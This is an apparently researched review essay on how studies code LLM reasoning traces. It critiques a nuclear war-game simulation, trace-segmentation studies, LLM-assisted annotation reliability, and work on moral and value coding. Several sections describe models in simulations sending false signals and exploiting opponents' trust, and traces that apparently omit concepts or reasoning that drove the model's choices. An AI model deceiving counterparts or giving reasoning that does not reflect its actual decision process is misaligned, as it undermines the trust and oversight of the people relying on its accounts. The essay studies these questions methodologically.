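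Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) provide the most detailed evidence on the text itself in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*. They had a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 play 250 Prisoner's Dilemma games against five fixed strategies. They interrupted the model after every sentence of its reasoning to measure which move it would make and which strategy it attributed to its opponent. Against an opponent that always cooperates, the best move is to defect, and the model's probability of defecting rose from 27% before reasoning to 83% afterward. Against Tit-for-Tat, reasoning lowered the probability of the best move from 71% to 35%.

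The model's choice typically settled only in the last 2% of the trace, after its view of the opponent had settled, which does not fit with the model choosing first and justifying the choice afterwards. Removing single sentences also changed what the model was likely to write in later ones, although this measures an effect on the rest of the trace, not on the move itself. So for this model, Payne and Alloui-Cros's view that reasoning about the opponent helps to produce the move looks broadly right. These results do not show that their two codes capture what mattered in short rationales from GPT-4o mini or Gemini.

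Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube also found signs that the trace was incomplete. They used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into the words it is disposed to produce. Words about punishment or retaliation appeared in the translation but never in the trace in 71% of rounds, and words about exploitation did so in 74%. But the tool lists 20 candidate words at every position, so a word can appear without affecting the move. The researchers did not test whether suppressing these concepts would have changed the model's play.

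## 780,000 words of reasoning from simulated nuclear crises

When a rationale predicts an opponent's next move, a researcher can check the prediction against what the opponent does. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, built such predictions into a nuclear war game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional powers, Alpha and Beta, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games. The games lasted 329 turns in all. Both sides made a decision every turn, so there are 658 decisions, with nearly 1,200 words of reasoning for each.

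Each turn, the model reflects on the situation, its opponent and its own abilities, then forecasts the opponent's next action. It then publicly signals what it intends to do and privately chooses an action, which may differ from the signal. Payne scores the 30 possible actions on a ladder from −95 (complete surrender) through 0 (a return to pre-crisis positions) to 1000 (strategic nuclear war), but the models see only verbal descriptions of them. Whoever acts more aggressively gains territory, and a large enough lead wins the game. Nine games could run for 40 turns, and the other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns.

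### Checking forecasts, signals and self-ratings

The forecasts are the best evidence in the study because a model makes each one before the opponent's action is revealed, and each can be scored by subtraction, without a coder's judgment.

| Model | Average forecast error | Bias | Forecast within 50 points | Action within 50 points of signal | Action higher than signal | Action lower than signal |
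|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 85 | −6 | 66% | 72% | 18% | 11% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | +43 | 59% | 75% | 10% | 15% |
| Gemini | 149 | −55 | 51% | 50% | 24% | 26% |

A positive bias means that opponents acted more aggressively than the model expected. GPT-5.2 tended to expect too little aggression and Gemini too much.

The forecasts would show insight into an opponent only if they beat a simple rule, such as predicting that the opponent will repeat its last action, and Payne doesn't make that comparison. Forecasting was also harder for some models than for others. About 80 of GPT-5.2's 280 forecasts come from its 40-turn game against itself, in which neither side went above level 125. If its average error in that game was, say, 25 points, its average error in its other games was about 126 points.

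The 50-point margin is also a problem because the ladder's steps are very uneven. Formal protests are at level 3 and border incursions at level 50, so a state that announces a protest but sends troops over the border counts as matching its signal. In the nuclear range, neighbouring options are mostly 75 to 150 points apart, so a difference of one step usually counts as a mismatch.

This matters for Payne's account of Claude as a cunning deceiver that built trust at low stakes and exploited it later. Claude matched its signals in 84% of cases below level 200, but exceeded them in 70% between 200 and 500 and in 60% above 500. If Payne used the same 50-point margin here, the scale alone produces part of this contrast. Sorting the cases by the action taken adds to it. A model's most aggressive actions would usually exceed its signals even if it picked the signals at random, because most possible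 signals are lower.

It is also unclear whether a false signal could mislead the opponent about the sender's action that turn. According to the appendix on the turn sequence, players see each other's signals only after both have acted. In that case, a false signal could only affect the sender's reputation in later turns. Another appendix describes signals as a way to communicate within the turn, so someone would have to check the code to see which is right.

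Each turn, the models rate their own skill at forecasting, judging credibility and reasoning about their own reasoning. Payne lists the chance to compare these ratings with performance among the study's innovations, but he publishes only quotations and no correlation. He calls GPT-5.2's self-appraisals accurate because of remarks like its comment that its awareness was "not yet translating into strong corrective mechanisms". An easy test would be to group a model's forecasts by its self-rating, or by its stated confidence (high, medium or low), and see whether the errors shrink as the ratings or confidence rise.

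### Words that came from the briefing

Payne writes that the models generated their strategic assessments "unprompted". But according to his appendix, the prompt for every turn includes questions about whether the opponent's signals match its actions, how well the opponent predicts the model's moves, and how well it judges the model's credibility. A model that discusses credibility is therefore answering a question in the prompt. Payne also counts 285 conditional threats, 241 by GPT-5.2 and 34 by Claude, but the prompt includes a request for a "conditional signal" every turn. Readers can learn from the difference between the two models, since both had the same prompt, but not from the mere presence of such reasoning.

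The word "unpredictable" has the same problem. Payne reports that Gemini treated unpredictability as a strategy in 29% of turns, Claude in 14% and GPT-5.2 in none. He connects this to the economist Thomas Schelling's argument that seeming irrational can be an advantage in bargaining. But the briefing describes Beta's leader as unpredictable, cunning and dramatic, with a decision style of "intuitive with bravado". Payne quotes Gemini's reference to its own "intuitive with bravado" style as an example of this strategy, when Gemini is repeating its instructions word for word. His footnote shows that one of the quotations he uses to illustrate Gemini's approach comes from Claude in the role of Beta.

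Opinions about opponents also came partly from the briefing. Alpha's intelligence file describes Beta's leader as erratic, with a "dangerously high" risk tolerance, and includes a warning about dramatic gestures. Although Payne says such characterisations "emerged organically", GPT-5.2 used much the same words when it wrote that Gemini's leadership profile suggested "erratic, dramatic gestures and dangerously high risk tolerance".

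The role can't explain everything. GPT-5.2 played Beta for 40 turns in its game against itself and, judging by its 0% rate, never took up the idea, so Gemini was probably more willing to adopt the part. Payne says the models' behaviour stayed distinctive whichever side they played. Publishing separate Alpha and Beta rates for each model would show how much of the 29% comes from the role.

In the scenarios about rising and declining powers, Payne finds reasoning like "this opportunity may not come again" in 100% of games and counts it as strong support for a theory of international relations. But Claude writes that "the scenario explicitly states" that the opportunity may not come again. The scenario prompts in the appendix do not contain this statement, so they are evidently incomplete.

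The setup may also have pushed the models towards escalation. *AI goes nuclear* (2026) reports an objection from Edward Geist of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, that the simulation seems to give strong incentives to escalate. The published rules support him. The more aggressive side gains territory, and in one scenario both leaders are told that success requires "decisive nuclear action". The prompt code for the deadline games also includes a statement that nuclear options could be important strategic tools. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the ladder, which Payne finds alarming. But the less aggressive side loses territory in this game, so the result is weak evidence that the models are generally unwilling to concede.

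Payne responds to a related worry, that the Cold War framing steered the models, by pointing out how differently they behaved under it. That is a good defence of the findings about differences between models, but not of those about the overall level of aggression, because a prompt can make all three models more aggressive and leave the differences intact.

### Concept rates without a codebook

Payne reports "explicit commitment reasoning" in 85% of games for Claude, 62% for GPT-5.2 and 71% for Gemini. He describes no codebook, coder or reliability check for these rates, or for judging whether a passage treats unpredictability as a strategy. *Did Kenneth Payne's nuclear AI study fuel a credibility crisis for Anthropic?*, a polemical critique, describes the public repository as containing two game scripts, a file of scenario texts and six briefing files. HotHardware's *AI Used Nukes With Terrifying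 Frequency In Tactical War Games Study* adds that it includes the tournament data. Others could use these materials to rerun the game and code the texts again, but neither description mentions anything that would show how Payne coded them. The rates could come from a keyword search, an LLM coder or his own reading, and each method is prone to different errors.

It is also unclear what total the percentages are based on. Each model took part in 13 games, or 14 counting both sides of its game against itself. A total of 13 could produce 85% and 62% but not 71%, while 14 could produce only 71%. A total of 34 games would fit all three figures. That may be a coincidence, but Payne also writes that twelve comeback victories make up 35% of games, which again implies about 34. He also labels one quotation as coming from turn 40 of a scenario that had a 15-turn limit. Some of the figures and quotations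 may therefore come from games outside the 21 he describes.

### 658 decisions but only 21 games

As with rationales from the same Prisoner's Dilemma match, decisions from the same game contain less information than decisions from separate games. Statisticians express the loss as a design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the average number of decisions per game, about 31. The ICC, or intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation that lies between games rather than within them. It is 0 if decisions from the same game are no more alike than decisions from different games, and 1 if all decisions in a game are identical. Payne does not report it. Assuming 0.3:

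design effect = 1 + 30 × 0.3 = 10

effective sample = 658 / 10 ≈ 66

The 658 decisions would then contain about as much information as 66 independent ones, and a percentage near 50% would have a margin of error of 12 points instead of 4. With an ICC of 0.1 the effective sample would be about 165, and with 0.5 about 41. The real loss is somewhat larger than the formula gives because the games differ widely in length, with GPT-5.2's game against itself accounting for 12% of all decisions.

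Under the same assumption, each model's forecasts carry about as much information as 40 independent ones. Claude had 66% of its forecasts within 50 points and Gemini had 51%. On that basis, the gap is only about 1.4 standard errors, so it could well be due to chance. Payne also argues that reasoning informs decisions, citing the fact that Claude, the best forecaster, won the most games. The three models rank in the same order on forecasting and on wins, but two random rankings of three items match one time in six.

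The game is the natural unit for his best-known finding. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models and won six of its eight deadline games. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of 0.06. The difference in how far it escalated is clearer, since it reached level 450 or higher in one of the four open-ended games and all eight deadline games (p = 0.02).

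So GPT-5.2 very probably behaved more aggressively in the deadline games. The deadline may not be the reason, as Payne acknowledges, because each scenario either always had a deadline or never did. Two of the deadline scenarios also threatened the player with national destruction or the overthrow of the regime, which could explain the aggression instead. Running the same scenario with and without a time limit would separate the two explanations.

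### An attack that GPT-5.2 did not choose

The simulation includes accidents. Whenever a player takes an action at level 125 or above, the program has a 5% to 15% chance of raising it by one to three steps, and it tells only that player that the increase was unintended. On turn 19 of a game against Gemini, GPT-5.2 chose level 725, an "Expanded Nuclear Campaign", and the program raised it three steps to 1000, strategic nuclear war.

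GPT-5.2 had described its choice as "controlled but decisive", with strikes "strictly limited to military targets". This fits level 725, defined on the ladder as multiple tactical strikes combined with a threat of strategic ones. But if a reader pairs the same rationale with level 1000, an attack on the capital and population centres, the model seems either deluded or dishonest.

Payne explains the accident in his main text and in some footnotes. In four other footnotes, he still writes that GPT-5.2 chose 1000 in this game or in another where it had chosen 950, and in one of them he adds that the model called the choice "controlled" and "limited". On the turn of the accident, GPT-5.2 signalled 725 and chose 725, but Payne also lists the turn as "Signal 725, Action 1000" and presents it as the moment when GPT-5.2 exploited its reputation for saying one thing and doing another.

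The same confusion may affect the totals. Accidents occurred 46 times, in 18 of the 21 games. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that Payne's chart of the models' actions includes these accidents without qualification. His table of nuclear thresholds, for example, shows GPT-5.2 reaching strategic nuclear war in 14% of its games, and both cases were accidents.

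An accident can also make an honest signal look false. The published rates imply that the models exceeded their signals in roughly 105 decisions. If Payne calculated those rates from the final actions, as his listing of turn 19 suggests, accidents could account for up to 46 of those decisions. To avoid this error, an analyst needs separate fields for the signalled, chosen and executed actions. Claims about reasoning should use the chosen action, and claims about what happened in the game should use the executed one.

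Payne also draws on the accidents to suggest that training on human feedback gave GPT-5.2 a lasting restraint, since it stopped short of 1000 even when facing defeat, though he concedes that outsiders can't prove this. But Claude never chose 1000 either, and Gemini chose it once, so the models stopped short of that level in 657 of the 658 decisions.

### What the quotations can support

Payne supports many of his claims with quotations, several dozen in total, but does not explain how he selected them. A quotation shows that a model wrote something once. In a corpus of 780,000 words, it is not hard to find passages that support almost any interpretation, and sometimes two conflicting ones.

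Payne argues that opponents in open-ended games could safely attack GPT-5.2 because they trusted its signals of restraint. He notes that opponents rated its resolve highly credible 51% of the time, the highest share for any model. But that figure covers all games, and in the open-ended ones the share was 43%, slightly below Claude's 46%. He also quotes Claude, in an open-ended game, describing GPT-5.2's credibility as "shattered" and its leaders as "systematic bluffers". Opponents may have trusted GPT-5.2 at some times and not at others, but the quotations don't establish which attitude was typical or which one led to the attacks.

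Other quotations do not support Payne's conclusions. As evidence that Claude knowingly exceeded its signals, he quotes it writing that it was escalating "significantly above my predicted opponent action". But Claude was comparing its action with its forecast of the opponent's, which the prompt requires in every decision, and did not mention its signal. Payne also contrasts Gemini, which explicitly threatened population centres, with GPT-5.2, which he says never threatened civilians. But GPT-5.2 chose level 850 in a game against Claude, and the ladder describes that level as targeting major cities and demanding surrender.

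Payne's *Shall we play a game?* (2026), an article for the university's website, has a better quotation from Claude, which writes that its opponents "likely expect continued restraint" and that its escalation exploits this mistake. The next step would be to measure how common such passages are. Claude exceeded its signal in only about 34 decisions, so one person could read all of those rationales in a day or two, count how many mention exploiting the opponent's expectations, and compare that share with the share in a random sample of cases where Claude kept to its signal.

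The same article changes a remark by Gemini about the needs of "State Beta" into one about the needs of "my state". The edit makes the text easier to follow but removes the clue that the model was playing a leader whom the briefing had described as unpredictable.

Even a complete count would not show whether the quoted reasons affected the choices. Payne argues that the models cannot fit their reasoning to a decision they have not yet made, because they write the reflection and forecast first and the program then passes both to the decision phase. This improves on asking for everything at once. But the model writes its private rationale in the same reply as the action, and the appendix lists the action first. If the replies follow that order, the private rationales came too late to influence the choices.

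### Two different findings of 95%

Payne reports that in 20 of 21 games (95%), both sides at least signalled that they might use nuclear weapons. At least one side reached level 450 or above, which he calls tactical nuclear use, also in 20 games. That label is too broad, because levels 850 and 950 are threats. Claude described level 850 as "staying below actual nuclear use". Payne notes that players made such strategic threats three times before anyone had used a weapon. If nobody used one later in those games either, the number of games with nuclear use could be as low as 17.

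The two findings merged as the story spread. King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), refers to threatened strikes in its first sentence, then quotes Payne as saying that there was tactical nuclear use in 95% of games. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* reports that nuclear weapons were used in 95% of 21 scenarios, but there were seven scenarios and 21 games. Common Dreams reports that the models "decided to deploy nuclear weapons" in 95% of scenarios, leaving out both the accidents and the threats.

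The rate depends heavily on the unit counted. Counting each side of each game separately, players reached level 450 in 32 of 42 cases, or 76%. The share of individual decisions is far lower, at most about 11%. Payne's appendix lists 28 choices at that level that were followed by another turn. Even if both sides also made such a choice in the final turn of every game, the total would be 70 of 658 decisions. A reader who hears that models used nuclear weapons 95% of the time may well take that as the share of decisions.

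A second statistic changed meaning in public reporting. In his article, Payne writes that opponents de-escalated only 25% of the time after a model used tactical nuclear weapons, and Axios repeats this. In the paper, the 25% covers all 268 nuclear-level actions, including mere signals. For level 450 and above, the main text gives 18% and an appendix gives 14%, or 4 of 28. The two figures may differ by a single case, since 5 of 28 is 18%. Payne takes these low rates as evidence that nuclear threats rarely deter, but he does not report how often players de-escalated after a conventional move. If they did so only 10% of the time, a rate of 14% could mean that nuclear weapons had some deterrent effect.

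## Coding reasoning traces sentence by sentence

Payne's concept rates are hard to interpret without a codebook. Two studies from late 2026 publish their codebooks and code whole reasoning traces piece by piece. *Does More Thinking Pay Off?* (Huang, Pang and colleagues, 2026) codes traces that models wrote while programming. *Seeing Is Not Knowing* (Ding, Zelazny and colleagues, 2026) codes traces in which models guessed teenagers' questionnaire answers from their Instagram messages. The two teams defined both "checking" and "a piece" differently, so it is a coincidence that checking made up about a third of the pieces both in the Instagram traces and in the programming traces about writing new code.

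### A codebook frozen before the count

Huang and colleagues gave 866 Python tasks to four open-weight reasoning models. Some tasks involved writing a new function (code generation), and others involved repairing a real project (bug fixing). The models wrote 3,464 traces, and the researchers coded separate samples of them in three phases.

Each trace was split at blank lines, and any piece longer than about 220 tokens was split again at words such as "Now", "Wait" and "Then". The coders gave each segment one code for its main activity. They did not know whether the model's program had worked, so a failure could not bias their reading of the reasoning.

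In the first phase, three people coded 12 traces without any preset categories, and two of them refined the resulting list on 36 more. By the end they were finding nothing that needed a new category, so they froze the list at six:

- sensemaking (restating or clarifying the task)
- diagnosis and localisation (finding the fault)
- strategy formation (choosing a plan)
- verification (checking a proposed answer)
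- revision and repair (changing an earlier idea or draft)
- closure (announcing that the answer is ready)

In the second phase, three people separately coded 92 segments from eight new traces, with a kappa of 0.79. They discussed their disagreements, clarified the rules for borderline cases, and then made those rules final too. In the third phase, two people applied the finished codebook to 3,943 segments from 104 new traces.

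Freezing the codebook matters because people who adjust categories while counting will fit them to quirks of those texts, and will code the first and last traces under different rules. Applying a frozen codebook to new traces can also reveal its weaknesses, as it did here. The two coders chose the same code for only 68.6% of segments, and kappa fell to 0.57, below the 0.667 minimum that content analysts accept even for tentative conclusions. Both coders had helped write the codebook, so outsiders would probably have agreed less.

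The second phase may have been too easy a test, since its traces averaged under 12 segments, compared with 48 in the first phase and 38 in the third. Agreement can depend heavily on how difficult the texts are. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), experts agreed with each other 93% of the time on texts that different LLM coders labelled alike, but only 60% of the time on texts that the LLM coders labelled differently. Of the two kappas that Huang and colleagues report, the 0.57 is the one that applies to their findings.

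A third coder labelled the 1,240 disputed segments independently, and the three then settled the final codes by discussion. These codes are probably better than one person's, but only a second panel coding the same segments could show how reliable they are.

In code generation, strategy formation made up 43.0% of segments, verification 34.3% and sensemaking 17.1%. In bug fixing, diagnosis made up 46.1%, strategy formation 37.1% and verification only 4.8%. A bug-fixing prompt often includes a failing test, and the coders usually counted reasoning about that test as diagnosis, while in code generation, reasoning about a test case would normally count as verification. The difference in verification therefore doesn't show that models check their work less when they fix bugs. A separate category for all reasoning about tests would make the two tasks easier to compare.

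Huang and colleagues warn that coding a sentence as "verification" describes the text and does not show that the model internally checked anything. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) describes traces in which a model apparently settles on an answer and then keeps writing steps towards it.

To test whether the later text was useful, Huang and colleagues had Qwen3-32B, with its own reasoning switched off, write solutions from either a full trace or only the first half. They found no statistically significant loss from removing the second half, but accuracy fell in seven of the eight code-generation comparisons. On one benchmark, Qwen3 scored 76.8% with its full traces, 74.2% with half and, in separate runs, 71.1% with none. Half the trace preserved only about half the benefit on that benchmark, so the second half may well matter.

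### What a length limit removes

To keep the work manageable, Huang and colleagues excluded traces of more than 3,000 tokens from the third phase. In other runs with the same settings, Qwen3's median trace was 3,318 tokens on one code-generation benchmark, 2,221 on the other and 3,469 on bug fixing. The limit therefore probably excluded more than half of Qwen3's traces on two of the three benchmarks. The other three models had medians of about 2,400 to 2,500 tokens on the first benchmark, so they lost fewer. Any difference between models in the coded sample could be due to the limit.

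The sample is meant to include short, medium and long traces. But the longest third of Qwen3's bug-fixing traces would all exceed the limit, so even the sample's "long" traces are shorter than that model's typical trace.

The limit probably also changed the mix of activities. Huang and colleagues open with a 7,430-token trace, of which 2,923 tokens (39%) are code revision. A trace that long could not have been included in the third phase, where revision, closure and diagnosis together made up only 5.6% of code-generation segments. This is weak evidence because it is a single trace and its percentage counts tokens rather than segments. However, *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) found, in 6,000 traces from a smaller Qwen3 model on competition mathematics, that incorrect traces contained more revision and more late bursts of backtracking. If long programming traces are similar, the limit removed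 many of the cases in which models get stuck.

The finding that code-generation traces consist mostly of planning and checking applies to traces of up to 3,000 tokens. This length limit also weakens the evidence that six categories are enough, because the final traces were shorter on average than those used to build the codebook.

A better way to save work is to keep the long traces and code only part of each. An analyst could pick a random run of about 40 segments from every trace, let the coders read what comes before it for context, and weight the results by trace length. This would take about as much coding as the 104 traces did.

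### One trace, four percentages

The choice of unit can change the results even more. Here is an invented trace, coded with the six categories above, for writing a function that returns the largest even number in a list. Blank lines separate the blocks.

| Block | Sentence | Code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The function should return the largest even number. | Sensemaking |
| 1 | The task doesn't cover lists without one, so I'll return None. | Sensemaking |
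| 2 | I can keep the even numbers and take the maximum. | Strategy formation |
| 2 | For 3, 8 and 5 that gives 8, which is right. | Verification |
| 3 | Wait, what happens with an empty list? | Verification |
| 3 | Taking the maximum would raise an error. | Verification |
| 3 | I'll set None as the default. | Revision and repair |
| 3 | Now an empty list gives None. | Verification |
| 3 | A list with only 1 and 3 gives None too. | Verification |
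| 4 | That works, so I'll write out the function. | Closure |

Five of the ten sentences (50%) are verification. If each block gets one code for its main activity, only the third block is verification, so the share is 25%. If the whole trace is coded for whether it contains any verification, the share is 100%. If the whole trace gets one code for its main purpose, a coder might well choose strategy formation, which makes the share 0%.

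Researchers must also choose how to average across traces. Suppose a second trace has 90 sentences, nine of them verification. Pooling the sentences from both traces gives 14 out of 100, or 14%. Averaging the two traces' own shares, 50% and 10%, gives 30%. A pooled figure mostly reflects the long traces, which is another reason dropping them can matter so much.

*TRACES* (2026) lists four ways of dividing a trace and finds no consensus on what a reasoning step is. Splitting a trace into sentences is easy to repeat but breaks up arguments. Splitting at blank lines keeps arguments together, but a model that uses more blank lines will produce more units. *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) has a language model split the trace wherever one mental operation ends and another begins. This method suits the study of reasoning best, but each split is a judgment,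 so its reliability also needs testing.

*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) split the same 100 traces in two ways, at blank lines and into sentences. Splitting into sentences raised the share of units with only one category from 73% to 89%, and the average number of units per trace from 112 to 182. No category's share changed by more than about 6 percentage points. Choosing between sentences and paragraphs may therefore matter less than choosing between either of them and the whole trace. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) used the whole trace as its unit and recorded whether each trace contained any verification. It also rated that verification as strong or weak, which helps because a single "let me double-check" is enough for a trace to count as containing verification.

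### A third of sentences, or a quarter of codes

Ding and colleagues coded reasoning traces one sentence at a time. They had ten open-weight models predict how 80 adolescents with a history of depression or suicidal thoughts had answered eight questionnaires. They then sampled 204 traces, half from low-error predictions and half from high-error ones. They gave each sentence a primary code, and added a secondary code if the sentence clearly had another function.

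Checking accounts for 33.4% of the primary codes but 24.1% of all codes, because it was almost never a secondary code. The definition of checking used for these figures also covers correcting or retracting an earlier step, which Huang and colleagues would code as revision and repair.

The sentence is a poor unit for testing the study's main conclusion, that models mistake visible behaviour for inner experience. One model, for example, gave a teenager the maximum score of 7 for belonging because of affectionate messages, when the teenager's own answers averaged 2. The codebook has a secondary code for inferring feelings or likely self-reports beyond the evidence. Calculations from the published shares put this code at about 1.0% of sentences in both the high-error and the low-error traces, so the sentence counts don't show models making this mistake more often when they were badly wrong.

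The conclusion could still be true, because one bad inference can determine a whole prediction. But its support comes from selected examples, not from the counts. A better test would count how many of the 102 traces in each group base their score on such a leap.

A language model had replaced the messages quoted in the traces with short descriptions, such as "Self-harm mention", to protect the teenagers' privacy. The coders therefore had to judge whether an inference went beyond the evidence without reading the original messages.

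### Why a kappa of 0.91 is not reliability

Two people separately coded 40 of the traces, containing 6,658 sentences, and reached a kappa of 0.865 on the primary codes. For the other 164 traces, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed the codes, and one person checked every proposal and corrected those that seemed wrong. If these traces were as long on average as the first 40, that person checked about 27,000 sentences. Kappa between the proposals and the corrected codes was 0.91.

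Ding and colleagues rightly call this figure "workflow concordance" rather than reliability, which requires coders who work independently. Here the second set of codes is an edited copy of the first, so a reviewer who approved everything without reading it would produce a perfect kappa of 1.

If the 0.91 refers to primary codes, the reviewer changed about 7.3% of them. Very different amounts of error are compatible with that number, even if every change was correct:

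| Proposed codes that were wrong | Wrong codes the reviewer caught | Codes changed | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.3% | all | 7.3% | 0% |
| 15% | about half | 7.3% | 7.7% |
| 30% | about a quarter | 7.3% | 22.7% |

By the same calculation, the two people who worked separately disagreed on about 11% of sentences. So the reviewer differed from the model less often than two trained people differed from each other. The model may have been very good, or the reviewer may have accepted codes they would not have chosen themselves.

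### People drift towards the labels they see

Experiments give reason to take the second possibility seriously. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 crowdworkers labelled quotations from community discussions by theme, some with a model's suggestions on screen and some without. Five people labelled each quotation, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. The majority's themes included 40% of those GPT-4 had chosen when people worked without suggestions, and 81% to 87% when they saw them. People shown suggestions worked no faster but generally felt more confident.

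This drift made the model look better than it was. Its F1 score, which combines missed and wrongly added labels into a number from 0 to 1, was 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. The drift also changed a result about motives for vaccine decisions. Across 200 quotations, people applied the label "basing decisions on data" 4 times without suggestions and 19 times with them.

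The themes were subjective and the labellers were not experts, so a trained reviewer with detailed rules would probably drift less. But drift also occurs outside crowdwork and with older models. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016) found that people who corrected a program's grammatical analyses anchored on its output, which made the program seem more accurate than it was.

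Some kinds of error are also harder to catch. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. They caught 82% of misspelt or invented numbers but only 31% of errors that had to be checked against the definitions in the instructions. Most coding errors are of the second kind. When reviewers also had to supply the right figure, they rejected fewer suggestions but made fewer needless corrections. A reviewer of codes also has to replace each one they reject.

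People working alone are not always right either. In *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026), an expert who did not know who had done the coding preferred the human version 51.5% of the time and the LLM version 48.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), people labelling large batches often missed about half the cases of a category, and a model found some of the missed cases. A model's suggestions can therefore improve the final codes, but the resulting codes can't then be used to test that model.

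### Coding the same texts separately

Wurgaft and colleagues found that their LLM coders agreed with people less than people agreed with each other. They represented each think-aloud transcript as a graph, with the available numbers as points and each arithmetic operation as a line between them. Two of the researchers and seven models separately built graphs for the same 50 randomly chosen trials. The team measured disagreement by the number of changes needed to turn one graph into another, adjusted for size.

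This does not show that GPT-5.6 Sol codes worse than people, because it is much newer than any of those seven models and choosing among 11 primary codes is easier than reconstructing a search. The two human coders had also designed the study together, which may have raised their agreement. But their figures can at least show when a model falls short, whereas workflow concordance can be high even when it does.

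A model can agree with humans more often than they agree with each other, even when everyone works separately, because a consistent model may be close to the average human judgment. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) reports 95.7% agreement between experts and an LLM coder, against 92.6% among the experts. How much weight these figures deserve depends on whether the experts could see the model's annotations while they reviewed the traces.

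Several studies avoid the problem with little extra work. For *Reasoning Patterns for Efficient AI Coding* (2026), two people independently recoded a random subset of traces, and their codes agreed with the LLM's at a kappa of 0.816. *WhoSaidIt* shows people the model's answer only after they have given their own. In *When Hate Meets Facts* (2026), the person who settles disagreements sees the competing labels in random order without knowing which came from a model.

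Ding and colleagues could get an independent figure with almost no extra work. They already have agreed human codes for 40 traces, so they could have GPT-5.6 Sol code those traces, leaving out any used as examples in its prompt, and compare its codes with the human ones. To measure the reviewer's drift as well, a second person could code a random sample of the other 164 traces without seeing the model's proposals.

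## Deriving categories from moral explanations and expressed values

The coders in the programming study built their six categories by reading traces until nothing new turned up. Analysts call this inductive coding because the categories come from the texts rather than from a codebook written beforehand. Nobody can read hundreds of thousands of texts this way, so researchers tend to borrow categories from an earlier study, or have a language model label every text and an algorithm group the labels.

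### Borrowed themes for 10,826 moral dilemmas

Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, used existing categories. Their posts come from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and others judge who was at fault. They collected 13,205 posts from October 2022 to March 2023, a period they chose so that the models would not have seen the posts in training. They then dropped deleted posts, very short posts and posts with a score (upvotes minus downvotes) below 25, which left 10,826.

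Seven models, including GPT-4, Claude Haiku and the small Llama 2 7B, assigned each post one of the forum's five verdicts and generated a paragraph explaining the choice. Most did this three times per post. The verdicts can be compared without interpretation, and they varied widely. The forum blamed only the other party in 76.4% of cases, GPT-4 in 75% and Llama 2 in 1%. GPT-4's repeated runs agreed with each other at an alpha of 0.85, but GPT-4 agreed with the forum at only 0.34.

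Sachdeva and van Nuenen categorized the explanations using six themes that Yudkin and colleagues had found in earlier posts from the same forum: fairness, feelings, harm, honesty, obligations in relationships, and social norms. Yudkin's team had labelled over 300,000 posts. Sachdeva and van Nuenen trained one classifier per theme on those posts, then ran the classifiers on both the new posts and the explanations. They checked about 100 predictions and judged them good enough, but they report no error rate.

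Borrowing classifiers saves work and makes the results comparable with the earlier study. But these classifiers were trained on first-person stories and were now applied to single paragraphs about such stories. An explanation could trigger them merely by retelling the plot. In one post, for example, a woman refuses to buy emergency contraception for her anxious sister, and Llama 2's explanation begins by restating that.

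The results fit this worry. Models invoked most themes about as often as the posts contained them, so the overall theme counts mainly describe what people on the forum argue about. Comparisons between models are more informative, because every model read the same posts. PaLM 2, for instance, appealed less to harm and more to obligations in relationships than the other models did.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen also found that GPT-4 cleared the poster 15% more often when its explanation invoked fairness, and they suggest that fairness "played a key role" in this. But the models probably wrote the label before the explanation. If so, the explanation could not have affected the verdict. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* specifies this order in a prompt for the same forum. Fairness also predicted verdicts in much the same way when Sachdeva and van Nuenen took the themes from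 the posts rather than the explanations, perhaps because people who write about unfair treatment have usually been treated unfairly.

Some of the study's best leads came from simply reading the models' outputs. Mistral 7B blamed both sides or neither in 75% of cases, and its outputs showed why. It interpreted the word "asshole" literally and judged whether anyone deserved the label. The researchers also noticed that certain models tended to blame posters who had retaliated against someone who wronged them. Retaliation isn't one of the six themes, but inductive coding of the explanations might well have made it one.

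### From 700,000 conversations to five groups of values

Huang, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) took the other approach in *Values in the Wild*. They drew a random sample of 700,000 Claude conversations from one week in February 2025. Claude 3.5 Haiku rated how much subjective judgment each one called for on a four-level scale, and they kept the top two levels, which left 308,210 conversations (44%). This filter would normally remove a request to debug a function but keep a question about how best to design an application. Most of the replies came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

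Claude 3.5 Sonnet then read each conversation and extracted the values that the assistant expressed or demonstrated, describing each in one to four words. This produced 3,307 distinct values, with an average of four per conversation. The most common were helpfulness (23.4% of conversations), professionalism (22.9%) and transparency (17.4%).

At this step, researchers must decide what counts as expressing a value, and their choice greatly affects the results. The main prompt includes values that the assistant only implies. When a second prompt covered explicit statements and excluded ordinary politeness and professionalism, values such as intellectual honesty became more prominent, at just 2.6% of conversations. The results for users' values also depended on the prompt. The prompt for listing users' explicit values yielded none in 54.9% of conversations, while the prompt for classifying Claude's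 reaction to users' values, which also counted strongly implied ones, yielded none in 35.7%.

To protect privacy, the pipeline also deletes any label that occurs in only one or a few conversations, so Claude may have expressed values that aren't on the list.

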